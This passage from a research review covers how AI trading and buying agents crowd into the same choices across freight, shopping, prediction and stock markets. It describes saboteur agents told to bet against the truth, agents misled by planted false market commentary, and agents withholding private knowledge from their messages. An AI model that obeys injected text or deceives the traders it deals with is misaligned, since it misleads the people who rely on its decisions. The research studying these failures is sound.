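When the platform limited each agent to a shorter list of carriers, drawn at random for each load, the results depended on the model. With GPT, the top three carriers' final share was between 26% and 31% for lists of up to ten carriers, then rose to 40% for fifteen and 43% for twenty. With Gemini, the share followed a similar pattern and reached 51%. With Claude, it stayed between 25% and 31% at every length, even though Claude had the same first-day favourite as the other models.

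Part of the rise occurs because longer lists overlap more. When each list shows three of the twenty carriers, a given carrier appears on only 15% of lists, so most agents can't choose it even if they prefer it. To estimate this effect, Ezaki and colleagues replayed the first day's preferences with lists of different lengths, keeping prices and ratings fixed. The top three carriers' share rose from 44% with three carriers on the list to 73% with ten and 80% with twenty. They attribute the shape of GPT's curve to this overlap. But the share rose mostly before ten carriers in the replay and mostly after ten with GPT, so the way agents responded to the market probably mattered too.

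Longer lists of carriers reduced shippers' surplus with all three models. Claude's choices did not become more concentrated as the lists grew, so concentration can't be the only reason. The researchers recommend showing fewer than about ten carriers, but they tested only a market of twenty, so the limit might instead be half the carriers in the market.

### What reduced the crowding

Ezaki and colleagues then tried four changes to the standard version. One showed how much capacity each carrier had left, updated after every booking. Another divided the shippers almost equally among GPT, Claude and Gemini. A third showed each carrier's recent popularity. The fourth kept the list in a fixed order, whereas the standard version shuffled it.

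| Change | Top three carriers' share at the end of the month |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Remaining capacity shown | 29% |
| Three providers mixed | 41% |
| Popularity shown | about 44% |
| List order fixed | about 42% |

The 46% is an average over ten runs, and the other figures are averages over five. Only showing capacity had an effect clearly larger than chance would explain. The effect appeared on the first day, when first choices were about as spread out as if they had been split evenly among nine carriers, compared with three in the standard version.

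Showing capacity also raised shippers' surplus by 0.22, from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose by only 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.76, so carriers must have lost about 0.09 through lower prices. In one standard run, shippers who put reliability first paid an average of 1.48, more than a delivery was worth to them. In a run that showed capacity, they paid 1.09. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the shippers' gain to loads that would otherwise have gone undelivered and argue that it was not a transfer from carriers, but that seems only partly right.

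### Why a mix of providers did not help

Information about capacity works because agents that book in turn can see different carriers available, so even identical agents can make different choices. Suppose fifty such agents, each with one load, all rank carriers A, B and C highest, and each carrier has room for three loads. If the agents can't see what is left, they all name the same three carriers, which deliver nine loads and turn away the other 41. Something similar happened when shippers ranked all twenty carriers by a fixed formula, and only 23% of loads were delivered. If the agents book in turn and can see what is left, the fourth finds A full and names B, C and D instead. Seventeen carriers are then enough for all fifty loads.

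Agents from different providers still had the same information, and GPT, Claude and Gemini all favoured the same carrier, so dividing the shippers among them still sent many to one carrier. The mixed market's 41% was almost exactly the average of the three models' separate results. Concentration here depended more on which model shippers used than on how many models were in the market. When every shipper used Claude, the market was much less concentrated than the mixed one, and about as spread out as the all-GPT market with capacity displayed.

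However, the test of mixing models was weak, because five runs could have missed a modest benefit and the agents shared the same instructions whichever model they used. Models that tended to choose different carriers would presumably have spread demand more. Diversifying providers is also a proposed safeguard in finance, against advisers all selling at once.

### When information about crowding backfires

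Telling every agent the same thing at the same time can make crowding worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had fifty GPT-5.4 mini agents choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The average trip depended on what the agents learned each morning:

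| Daily message to all agents | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that others might follow it | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day and met the same crowd on the other one. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road because they expected everyone else to leave it. When 47 of the 50 agents were on the crowded road, any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people given the same tip and warning stayed split almost evenly between the roads. Claude and Gemini agents also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but they did not settle on one road.

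Giving agents different information helped here too. In groups of twenty, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents were warned and the others were given yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everyone did. Updating capacity after each booking had a similar effect on the freight platform. Results might be much worse on a platform that published capacity once each morning, since every agent would see the same empty trucks.

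Crowding can also cancel the advantage of a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ran a small pilot in which 11 agents repeatedly chose one of two sides and won if they were in the minority. A single agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than those using the weaker Flash-Lite, but when six used Pro, they did worse.

### Shopping agents

Agents that buy for consumers can concentrate demand in other ways. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with AI agents on both sides. Its larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and accepted or ignored their proposals.

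Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports first-proposal rates of 100% for GPT-4o, 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from improving its offer. A business that was always the fastest could win most customers even if their agents had no shared view of its quality. But Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses in a related test of list position. If they did so here too, the customers lost nothing by taking the first proposal, and the agents might have waited if they had expected better offers.

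Longer lists of search results also hurt customers in this market. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. This was probably because their agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals. Unlike the freight buyers, these customers were not competing for scarce capacity.

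The freight agents agreed on one favourite, but agents buying other products do not always agree. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave agents a page of eight products and ran 1,000 trials in each of eight categories, with the products in random positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A mix of providers would have spread demand for watches more than Claude alone, but it would not have helped certain stapler brands, which none of the three models ever chose.

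All three models also favoured the top row of the shopping page, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. Freight agents may have agreed more because they compared carriers mainly on a few numbers, whereas position preferences like these can affect choices more on a shopping page.

Concentration also hurts different people in the two markets. A popular carrier runs out of trucks, so shippers pay higher prices or go without. A popular stapler is usually easy to restock, so most of the harm falls on rival sellers and on shoppers whose tastes differ from the model's. Sellers also face sudden changes in demand when a provider updates its model. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, products' market shares changed substantially, and the model's preference moved from products in the bottom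 row to those in the top row. If most shoppers used one model, an update like this could suddenly take away much of a seller's business, even if its product and price stayed the same.

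## A prediction market whose traders are copies of one model

A prediction market trades shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. With a $1 payout, a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance of the event. Unlike the good in Smith's double auction, a share is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much until the outcome is clear. If all the traders run on one model, buyers and sellers can misjudge the share's value in the same direction.

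### How a trade moves the price

Experiments often use the logarithmic market scoring rule, a design that Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, presents as a cross between a betting market and a scheme that rewards individual forecasters for accuracy. A program sells shares in either outcome at any time, so traders never wait for a partner. If it has sold q₁ shares in the first outcome and q₂ in the second, the price of the first is

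e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A purchase moves the price less when b is larger. Raising the price from p to p′ costs b ln((1−p)/(1−p′)), and the buyer makes a profit of b ln(p′/p) if the outcome happens. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader who considers only the current trade expects to gain most by moving the price to their own estimate. In exchange for this information, the operator risks losing up to b ln 2 on a question with two outcomes. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) says that newer platforms tend to prefer other designs, partly because customers find them easier to follow.

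Suppose b is 100, shares in each of two possible answers to a question cost 50 cents, and an agent with $100 is 90% confident in the first answer. In the experiment described below, an agent bets a fraction of its money equal to its confidence minus the price, so this agent bets $40. The $40 buys about 68 shares and raises the price to 66 cents. The agent gains $28 if the answer is right and loses $40 if it is wrong. If nine more agents with the same budget and opinion each bet once, the price reaches 87 cents.

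If the ten agents are copies that nearly always agree, the price will reach 87 cents whether their answer is right or wrong. Independent agents would often bet against each other, and the price would reflect how many favoured each answer. If each was right 70% of the time, a majority vote of ten, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right about 90% of the time.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula for what a group gains by averaging its forecasts. The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If two agents forecast 90% and 50% for an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the 0.04 reduction comes entirely from their disagreement. Two copies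 of one model that both forecast 70% would gain nothing from averaging.

### Ten copies of a small model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran such markets with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old open-weight model. Ten agents started with $100 each and traded in random order over three rounds. Each agent saw a question, two possible answers and their current prices, then chose an answer and stated its confidence. A program placed the bet using the rule above, unless the agent's confidence was below the price. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Agents kept their winnings and losses through 50 questions, so accurate ones gained more influence over prices.

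The correlation between two copies' errors averaged 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more copies made almost no difference:

| Agents | Effective number of agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, outside a market | 1 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 1.41 | 67.6% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 1.43 | 66.0% |
| 40 | 1.48 | 69.6% |

In Begin and colleagues' main comparison, the ten-agent market scored 67.6%, and they conclude that it fails to match one agent working alone. But the market's margin of error was about 5 points, and ten honest agents scored 70.4% in another run, so it is safer to conclude only that the nine extra copies did not improve the score.

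Copies that answered alone still had an error correlation of 0.59, so most of the similarity between agents comes from the model rather than from following the same market price. For copies, the correlation largely measures how consistently the model answers the same question. A model that always got the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong would have a correlation of 1 and still be an excellent forecaster. The danger is that an observer may mistake ten copies' trades for ten independent opinions.

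Begin and colleagues also replaced some agents with saboteurs, who were told to bet against the truth, and compared the market with a debate in which agents read one another's arguments. With nine honest agents and one saboteur, the debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine saboteurs, the debate was right 44.0% of the time and the market 59.6%. The market's accuracy rose to about 75% when saboteurs skipped bets once the right answer cost more than 65 cents. Begin and colleagues take this as a sign that the cost of moving a confident market deters attacks. But the program used the true answer to apply this rule, so it held back saboteurs only where the market was already right.

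### Why preference training makes copies more alike

Developers train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, and supervised training then teaches it to imitate example answers. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour those that raters preferred. Begin and colleagues compared models saved before and after this last step, which used a common method called direct preference optimization:

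| Model | Error correlation, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56, 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47, 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B | 0.18, 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

The Tulu models, from the research institute AllenAI, provide better evidence because Princeton's model was barely better than guessing before preference training, and random guesses produce uncorrelated errors. A later stage of training on tasks with checkable answers raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation only from 0.80 to 0.83.

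Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show mathematically why preference training can narrow a model's answers. When raters choose between two answers, the ideal result of the training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × (share of raters who prefer it)^(1/β)

β controls how strongly the training penalises departures from the earlier model, and developers usually set it between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the two answers were equally likely before training, and 80% of raters prefer the first. At a β of 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 60–40 split among raters becomes 98–2. Two copies would have agreed half the time before training, and would agree 97% of the time afterwards.

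Real training may stop short of this ideal, but raters can add to the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers that the earlier model already gave a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference could be especially harmful on questions about popular misconceptions, where the conventional answer is often wrong.

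Supervised training can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers varied in meaning at each stage of training of Olmo 3, another open model. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of its original variety in supervised training and 4% in preference training. A general-purpose version lost 38% and 23%, respectively. The reasoning version had learned from the answers of two other models, which may explain its large early loss. The study measured variety in meaning rather than independence of errors, but its results suggest that developers can't fix the problem by changing preference training alone.

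A group of copies can also be more accurate even when their errors are more correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a study of stock tips from language models, uses a model of correlated voters whose chance of error varies between questions according to a beta distribution. With the figures for Tulu 3 70B before preference training, the voting model implies that a majority vote of any number of copies would be right at most about 71% of the time, 3 points better than one copy. After preference training, extra copies would add less than 1 point, but a single copy was already right 78% of the time.

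### Roles, temperatures and mixed models

Begin and colleagues tried two ways of making ten Llama agents differ. In one, they assigned the agents roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. In the other, they gave each agent a different temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.8.

| Ten agents | Error correlation | Effective number of agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions and temperature | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
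| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

Assigning roles worked better than varying the temperature, although the improvement in accuracy is within the margin of error. Varying the temperature made errors more independent partly by adding new ones. When all the agents used a temperature of 1.5, the correlation between their errors fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%.

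Begin and colleagues recommend mixing models as the strongest remedy. Across Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4, errors had an average correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model. The researchers estimate that mixing Llama with Qwen2.5 would raise the effective number of agents to about 2.3, but they seem to treat all ten agents as different models. In a market with five of each, 20 of the 45 pairs would still be copies, and the reported correlations imply an effective number of about 1.9. Mixing two models would then be no better than giving one model different roles. The researchers don't report how accurate a mixed market was.

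### Newer models and real forecasts

TruthfulQA may exaggerate the problem, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same text. But stronger models also make similar forecasts about real events. Aitchison and colleagues used 113 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus to test GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model trained for forecasting. They searched for the best way to divide five forecasts among these models, using each at most three times. The best team used the forecasting model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. Grok ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. These differences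 are small, and the study gives no margins of error.

Forecasting models can also be biased in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A market of agents with this bias would probably overprice "Yes" shares, even if their models came from different companies. The human crowd on Metaculus had about half the squared error of the best model, but people could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and its background.

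Zhang's records of real-time stock recommendations suggest a similar bias. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek rated 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three rated the same stock, they all recommended buying it more than 95% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Models that all recommend buying a stock are right or wrong together, so the correlation mostly reflects how rarely they recommended selling. The records come from one person's trading system and mostly cover technology stocks, so other markets could look different.

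Before a prediction market can pay out, someone also has to decide which outcome happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama on this task. If the traders and the judge shared a model, the market might pay out on a wrong answer that the traders had backed.

### When the traders know different things

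Begin and colleagues' agents had no private information, so their market could only combine several attempts at the same question. Real markets are most useful when traders know different things. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this case using the same scoring rule. Three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false.

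In the first three versions, each agent knew one of the facts. In the very hard version, each knew two, and a different one was missing for each agent. Together, the agents always had enough information to know the answer. The table shows how often the final price was within 10 pence of the share's true value, £1 or nothing:

| Version | "Yes" requires | Facts that were true | January 2026 models | April 2026 models |
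|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two true facts | Three | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Three true facts | Two | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | Three true facts | Three | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two true facts | Three | 18.7% | 16.7% |

In the easy version, the first agent knows that one fact is true, so it should move the price to 75 pence. The second can infer this fact from the price, add its own and move the price to £1.

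The very hard version requires the agents to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first agent sees two true facts and can't tell whether the third is true, so it sets the price at 50 pence. This price reveals that it did not see two false facts, because it would then have known the answer was "No". The second agent is equally unsure and leaves the price unchanged. The third should reason that if the fact it can't see were false, the second agent would have known the answer was "Yes" and raised the price to £1. All three facts must therefore be true, which makes the answer "No".

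The January test covered 1,772 markets and eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The April test used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in another 576 markets. In the very hard version, the newer models were no better at finding the right price, but they made fewer extreme errors. The share of markets that were confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 50 pence rose from 38% to 66%. Galanis compares this with laboratory studies in which people rarely managed more than two steps of such reasoning. In the January test, longer trading and public messages did not clearly improve the results, and agents often withheld what they knew from their messages.

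These results show that copies can produce an accurate price when each has different information. Three of the four April teams consisted of copies of one model. Even if the mixed team succeeded in every easy market, the copies must have succeeded in at least 74% of theirs. They had to learn from each other's trades, because an agent that used only its own fact would have stopped at 75 pence. The perfect score in the medium version is less impressive, since the last agent to trade knew that one fact was false and needed no help from the others.

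The experiment doesn't establish whether mixed teams do better than teams of copies. Galanis measured a team's diversity by how much its models differed in general ability, and found that diversity reduced errors only in the worst-performing markets. By this measure, three equally able models from rival companies are no more diverse than three copies. Sharing a model could even help traders with different information, because a copy may be better than a different model at inferring another copy's information from its trades.

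## A simulated stock market fed false news

Every share trade needs a buyer and a seller who both expect to gain. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that new information alone may give rational traders no reason to trade. Suppose a share will be worth $120 if a drug trial succeeds and $80 if it fails. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the price is $100. One trader then learns something that raises her estimate of success to 70%. The share is now worth $108 to her, so she offers $104. The owner has no news of his own, but he should reason that anyone offering $104 must have good news, and refuse to sell. The same reasoning rules out every other price she would pay.

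The theorem assumes that traders start with the same beliefs, interpret information in the same way, know that everyone is rational and have no other reason to trade, such as needing cash. Real markets are busy partly because people interpret the same news differently. Traders who share a model should differ less. In a large market where traders' errors have correlation ρ and a typical size of σ, a typical estimate differs from the average by σ√(1−ρ). If traders buy or sell in proportion to that difference, volume at a ρ of 0.7 is 55% of what it would be with independent errors. The average estimate is then off by σ√ρ, or 84% of a single trader's typical error, so the price can be badly wrong even when volume is low.

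Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that, as expected, AI traders exchanged more shares when their price forecasts differed more. The study used 14 models, and each simulated market had either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. All agents started with the same cash and shares, and over 20 rounds they forecast prices and submitted orders. Copies of one model could come to disagree because each kept its own notes from round to round. The result is only a correlation, and a price bubble could increase both disagreement and trading.

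### Corrections and remainders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So, De Simone, Pozniak and Lo study what similar traders do to a share's price. They split each trader's order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

λ is the number of shares the trader buys, on average, for each dollar by which the share is underpriced. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a trader with a λ of 1.25 buys 25 shares to correct the price. If it actually buys 31, the remainder is 6. The extra purchase might be a response to a recent price rise, a story in the news or the trader's own cash position, and it may be quite sensible.

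Adding traders averages away only the independent part of the remainders, as with correlated estimates. The risk floor is again ρσ², where ρ is now the correlation between the remainders and σ² is their variance.

To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the mispricing, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each model's orders that the mispricing explained, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. However many such models traded, they would therefore count as no more than about 2.1 independent ones.

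Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Average capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained just under half of the variation in similarity between pairs using capability scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and 58% using scores from the MMLU-Pro exam. Of the two factors, only capability was statistically significant.

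This evidence is weaker than it looks because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. An appendix lists eight models for the experiment, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, has a far lower Chatbot Arena score than the rest. If it was among the seven and traded erratically, it alone would have produced six pairs with both low capability and low correlation. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often a link this strong appeared by chance.

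Ross and colleagues also conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. But the eight models come from four companies, two from each, and the 21 pairs cover only seven of the models, so only three pairs shared a provider. With so few, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest provider effect like the one Kim and colleagues found in exam answers.

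Remainders can also be correlated without the models sharing a mistake. If two models both buy more when analysts are optimistic, their remainders will be correlated, but this harms the market only if the analysts are wrong.

### Sound information

The researchers then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. Its true value was $100 at first, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after another third. Copies of one model traded alongside noise traders, which are programs that buy and sell random amounts. The AI agents saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round the price changed as follows:

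new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

δ measures how strongly orders move the price. If every trader has the same λ, their corrections remove a fraction δλ of the mispricing each round. With a λ of 1.25 and a δ of 0.4, for example, a $20 gap shrinks to $10 and then to $5.

Prices stayed closer to the true value as AI agents replaced noise traders. With only AI agents in the market, the results were:

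| Model | λ | Average distance from true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The most capable model, Sonnet, did worst because it traded most cautiously. Under this price rule, bolder trading helps only up to a point. The price overshoots if δλ is above 1, and each correction widens the gap if δλ is above 2. Identical bold traders could therefore destabilise a market in which orders move prices easily.

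Agents with an estimate of the true value predictably set better prices than programs that traded at random. The simulation shows that a shared model does little damage when its information is sound, but it does not show whether several different models would have done better.

### False commentary

In a further experiment, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, all three models still kept prices closer to the true value than noise traders did. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. Pricing errors then grew as AI agents replaced noise traders, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. The false comments reduced the share of orders that moved the price towards the true value from 100% for all three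 models to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

Part of this effect comes from agents simply following the instruction. If an estimate is 25–30% too high, the correct figure is 20–23% below it, so agents that followed the instruction exactly would push the price to 20–23% below the true value and keep it there. Any purchase would then count as a correction and any sale as an error. About half of their orders would therefore go in the right direction, much as Haiku's and Sonnet's did.

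But obedience may not explain the whole effect. The share's true value averaged about $103, so perfectly obedient agents would have made an average error of about $21 to $24. If the price started at $100, noise traders would have been off by at least about $10, because nothing would have drawn the price towards the new values. Obedience alone would then make the error little more than twice the noise traders', so the agents probably pushed the price even further down than the commentary suggested. There were only three runs of each version, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

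Nor does the damage depend on a shared model. Five different models, or five people, who believed the same comments would have made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues allow for this in their theory. Part of the remainder, with variance A, is common to copies of one model. Another part, with variance B, is common to all traders because they read the same news or run short of cash at the same time. In a large market divided equally among k unrelated models, the floor is

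B + A/k

Adding models reduces only the second term. If A and B are both 0.01, the floor is 0.02 with one model and 0.012 with five. False news raises B. Since each simulated market contained only one model, the experiments can't show how much of the floor a mixture of models would have removed.

Reading the same documents can by itself make AI agents trade much more alike. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* describes agents that traded on past cryptocurrency prices without communicating. They all had the same market data, but the correlation between their trades was 0.04 when each read different documents and 0.41 when they all read the same ones.

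Agents seem less inclined to copy one another's trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analyst ratings that appeared in their prompts. The two findings are compatible if models treat text in a prompt as information meant for them but other traders' actions as weak evidence. In that case, a false story would be more dangerous than a sudden wave of selling by other traders.

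### Markets with several models

Mixing models can make a market less stable. In *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast a share's price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest on cash. The true value is 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so even a forecast that is far too high nearly comes true when everyone shares it.

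Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three rounds. When all six agents used the same model, 14 of the 15 models tested either always formed a bubble or never did. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, while Qwen3-14B always produced a bubble. In the original 2008 experiment with people, five of the six groups formed one. The all-Gemini markets were therefore far more stable than the human ones, but Gemini recognised the experiment, so its forecasts may partly reflect accounts of it in the training data.

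The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of them formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, but bubbles formed in 52% of the mixed market's 50 runs. Giving each model its own market would have produced bubbles in two of the six markets, or 33%. In 12% of the mixed runs, the bubble came after about 25 fairly calm rounds, so early stability was a poor predictor of later stability.

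The stable models contributed to these bubbles by adapting to the others. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and began predicting what the others would predict. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and bubbles grew and burst faster than in all-Qwen markets. GPT-5 Mini also began following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320 points and slowed the bubbles' growth. Agents in this market earn money by predicting the price rather than the true value, so an agent that knows the true value has little reason to forecast it once the others ignore it.

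The simulation tested only one mixture of six models, and other mixtures might behave differently. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three mixed markets with six much older models, and a bubble formed in only one of the markets.

A mixture can also be less varied in practice than it looks, because each agent decides whether to trade. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's layoff experiment, adding explanations to the announcement drew more Mistral agents into the market. Across 30 simulated markets, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by 54 when the announcement gave only the facts, but buy orders outnumbered sell orders by 55 when it included explanations, mainly because the Mistral agents that traded never sold.

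The wording of an announcement about issuing shares to raise money again changed which models traded, but hardly affected the balance of orders. Llama agents placed most of the orders when the text was purely factual. Trading was as concentrated as if about 1.5 models had shared it equally, even though three were present in equal numbers. The researchers later tested six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to otherwise identical facts. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one model to another, and 14% in a repeat with different wording. The same models gained in both tests in only three of the six events, so an exchange could not easily predict which models would dominate.

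Mixing models had one clear benefit, which was that fewer markets became one-sided. After the share issue, agents in the all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, and agents in the all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. Only four of the 30 mixed markets were completely one-sided. If all the traders in a real market wanted to buy, they couldn't trade with one another, and the price would probably jump until someone else was willing to sell. Li and Bandyopadhyay could not observe such jumps, because large standing orders from outside the group of agents kept the price between 99.5 and 100. The three models they used are also small and old.

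### A real market with one model

DX Terminal Pro, a cryptocurrency market, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026 with real money. Users put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, and AI agents used it to trade 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them. Users set preferences such as risk and wrote strategies, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. According to Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, every agent used the same Qwen model, settings and prompt template. The researchers work for the company that ran the market.

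The agents often crowded into the same trades. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks. The researchers also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. This threshold is easy to meet, because the agents took about 100 actions every ten minutes.

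On the other hand, 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that included both buying and selling. If that figure covers all 12 tokens together, it is weaker evidence that the agents disagreed, since a typical period would then contain about 50 actions. More importantly, no group of agents used another model. People who buy memecoins also follow crowds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the crowding came from the agents sharing Qwen.

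A test before the launch provides a clearer example of a shared mistake. The market periodically eliminated a token and compensated its holders, but the prompt didn't explain the payout. When one token's price crashed during an elimination, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, apparently without understanding that holders would be compensated. Barton and colleagues then added an explanation to the prompt, and the agents later invested 78% of their capital, up from 43%.

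The information shown to agents can also cause crowding. In the company's next trading system, where nearly all agents used a newer Qwen model, agents saw a list of the three assets that had gained most. They chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Agents with different models might well crowd in the same way if they all used this list.

### When ChatGPT stops working

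Most evidence from ordinary stock markets concerns people who consult chatbots, not agents that trade by themselves. ChatGPT's unexpected outages provide a natural experiment because many investors lose access to the same source of advice at once. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) compared each of 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

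Small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some use it to trade. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute price changes accounted for 11.4% of the variation across the market during outages and 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, and the cost of trading fell slightly. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike and turns their separate mistakes into a risk that diversification can't remove.

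The volatility estimate seems too large for this explanation, because a slight drop in small investors' trading would have to reduce market-wide volatility by over a quarter. The study covers more than 1.5 million observations of individual stocks, but market-wide volatility is the same for all stocks at any moment, so the sample for this result is only 21 outages. A few unusually calm afternoons could have had a large effect on the estimate.

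The evidence on opinions is also indirect. The study infers disagreement from unusually high trading volume, adjusted for other influences, and has no record of what investors asked ChatGPT or how they traded afterwards. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes another outage study, which found that overall trading volume fell significantly. If ChatGPT narrows disagreement, trading should rise during outages. A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT also draws more people into the market by making research easier, which would increase trading by more than the narrower disagreement reduces it.

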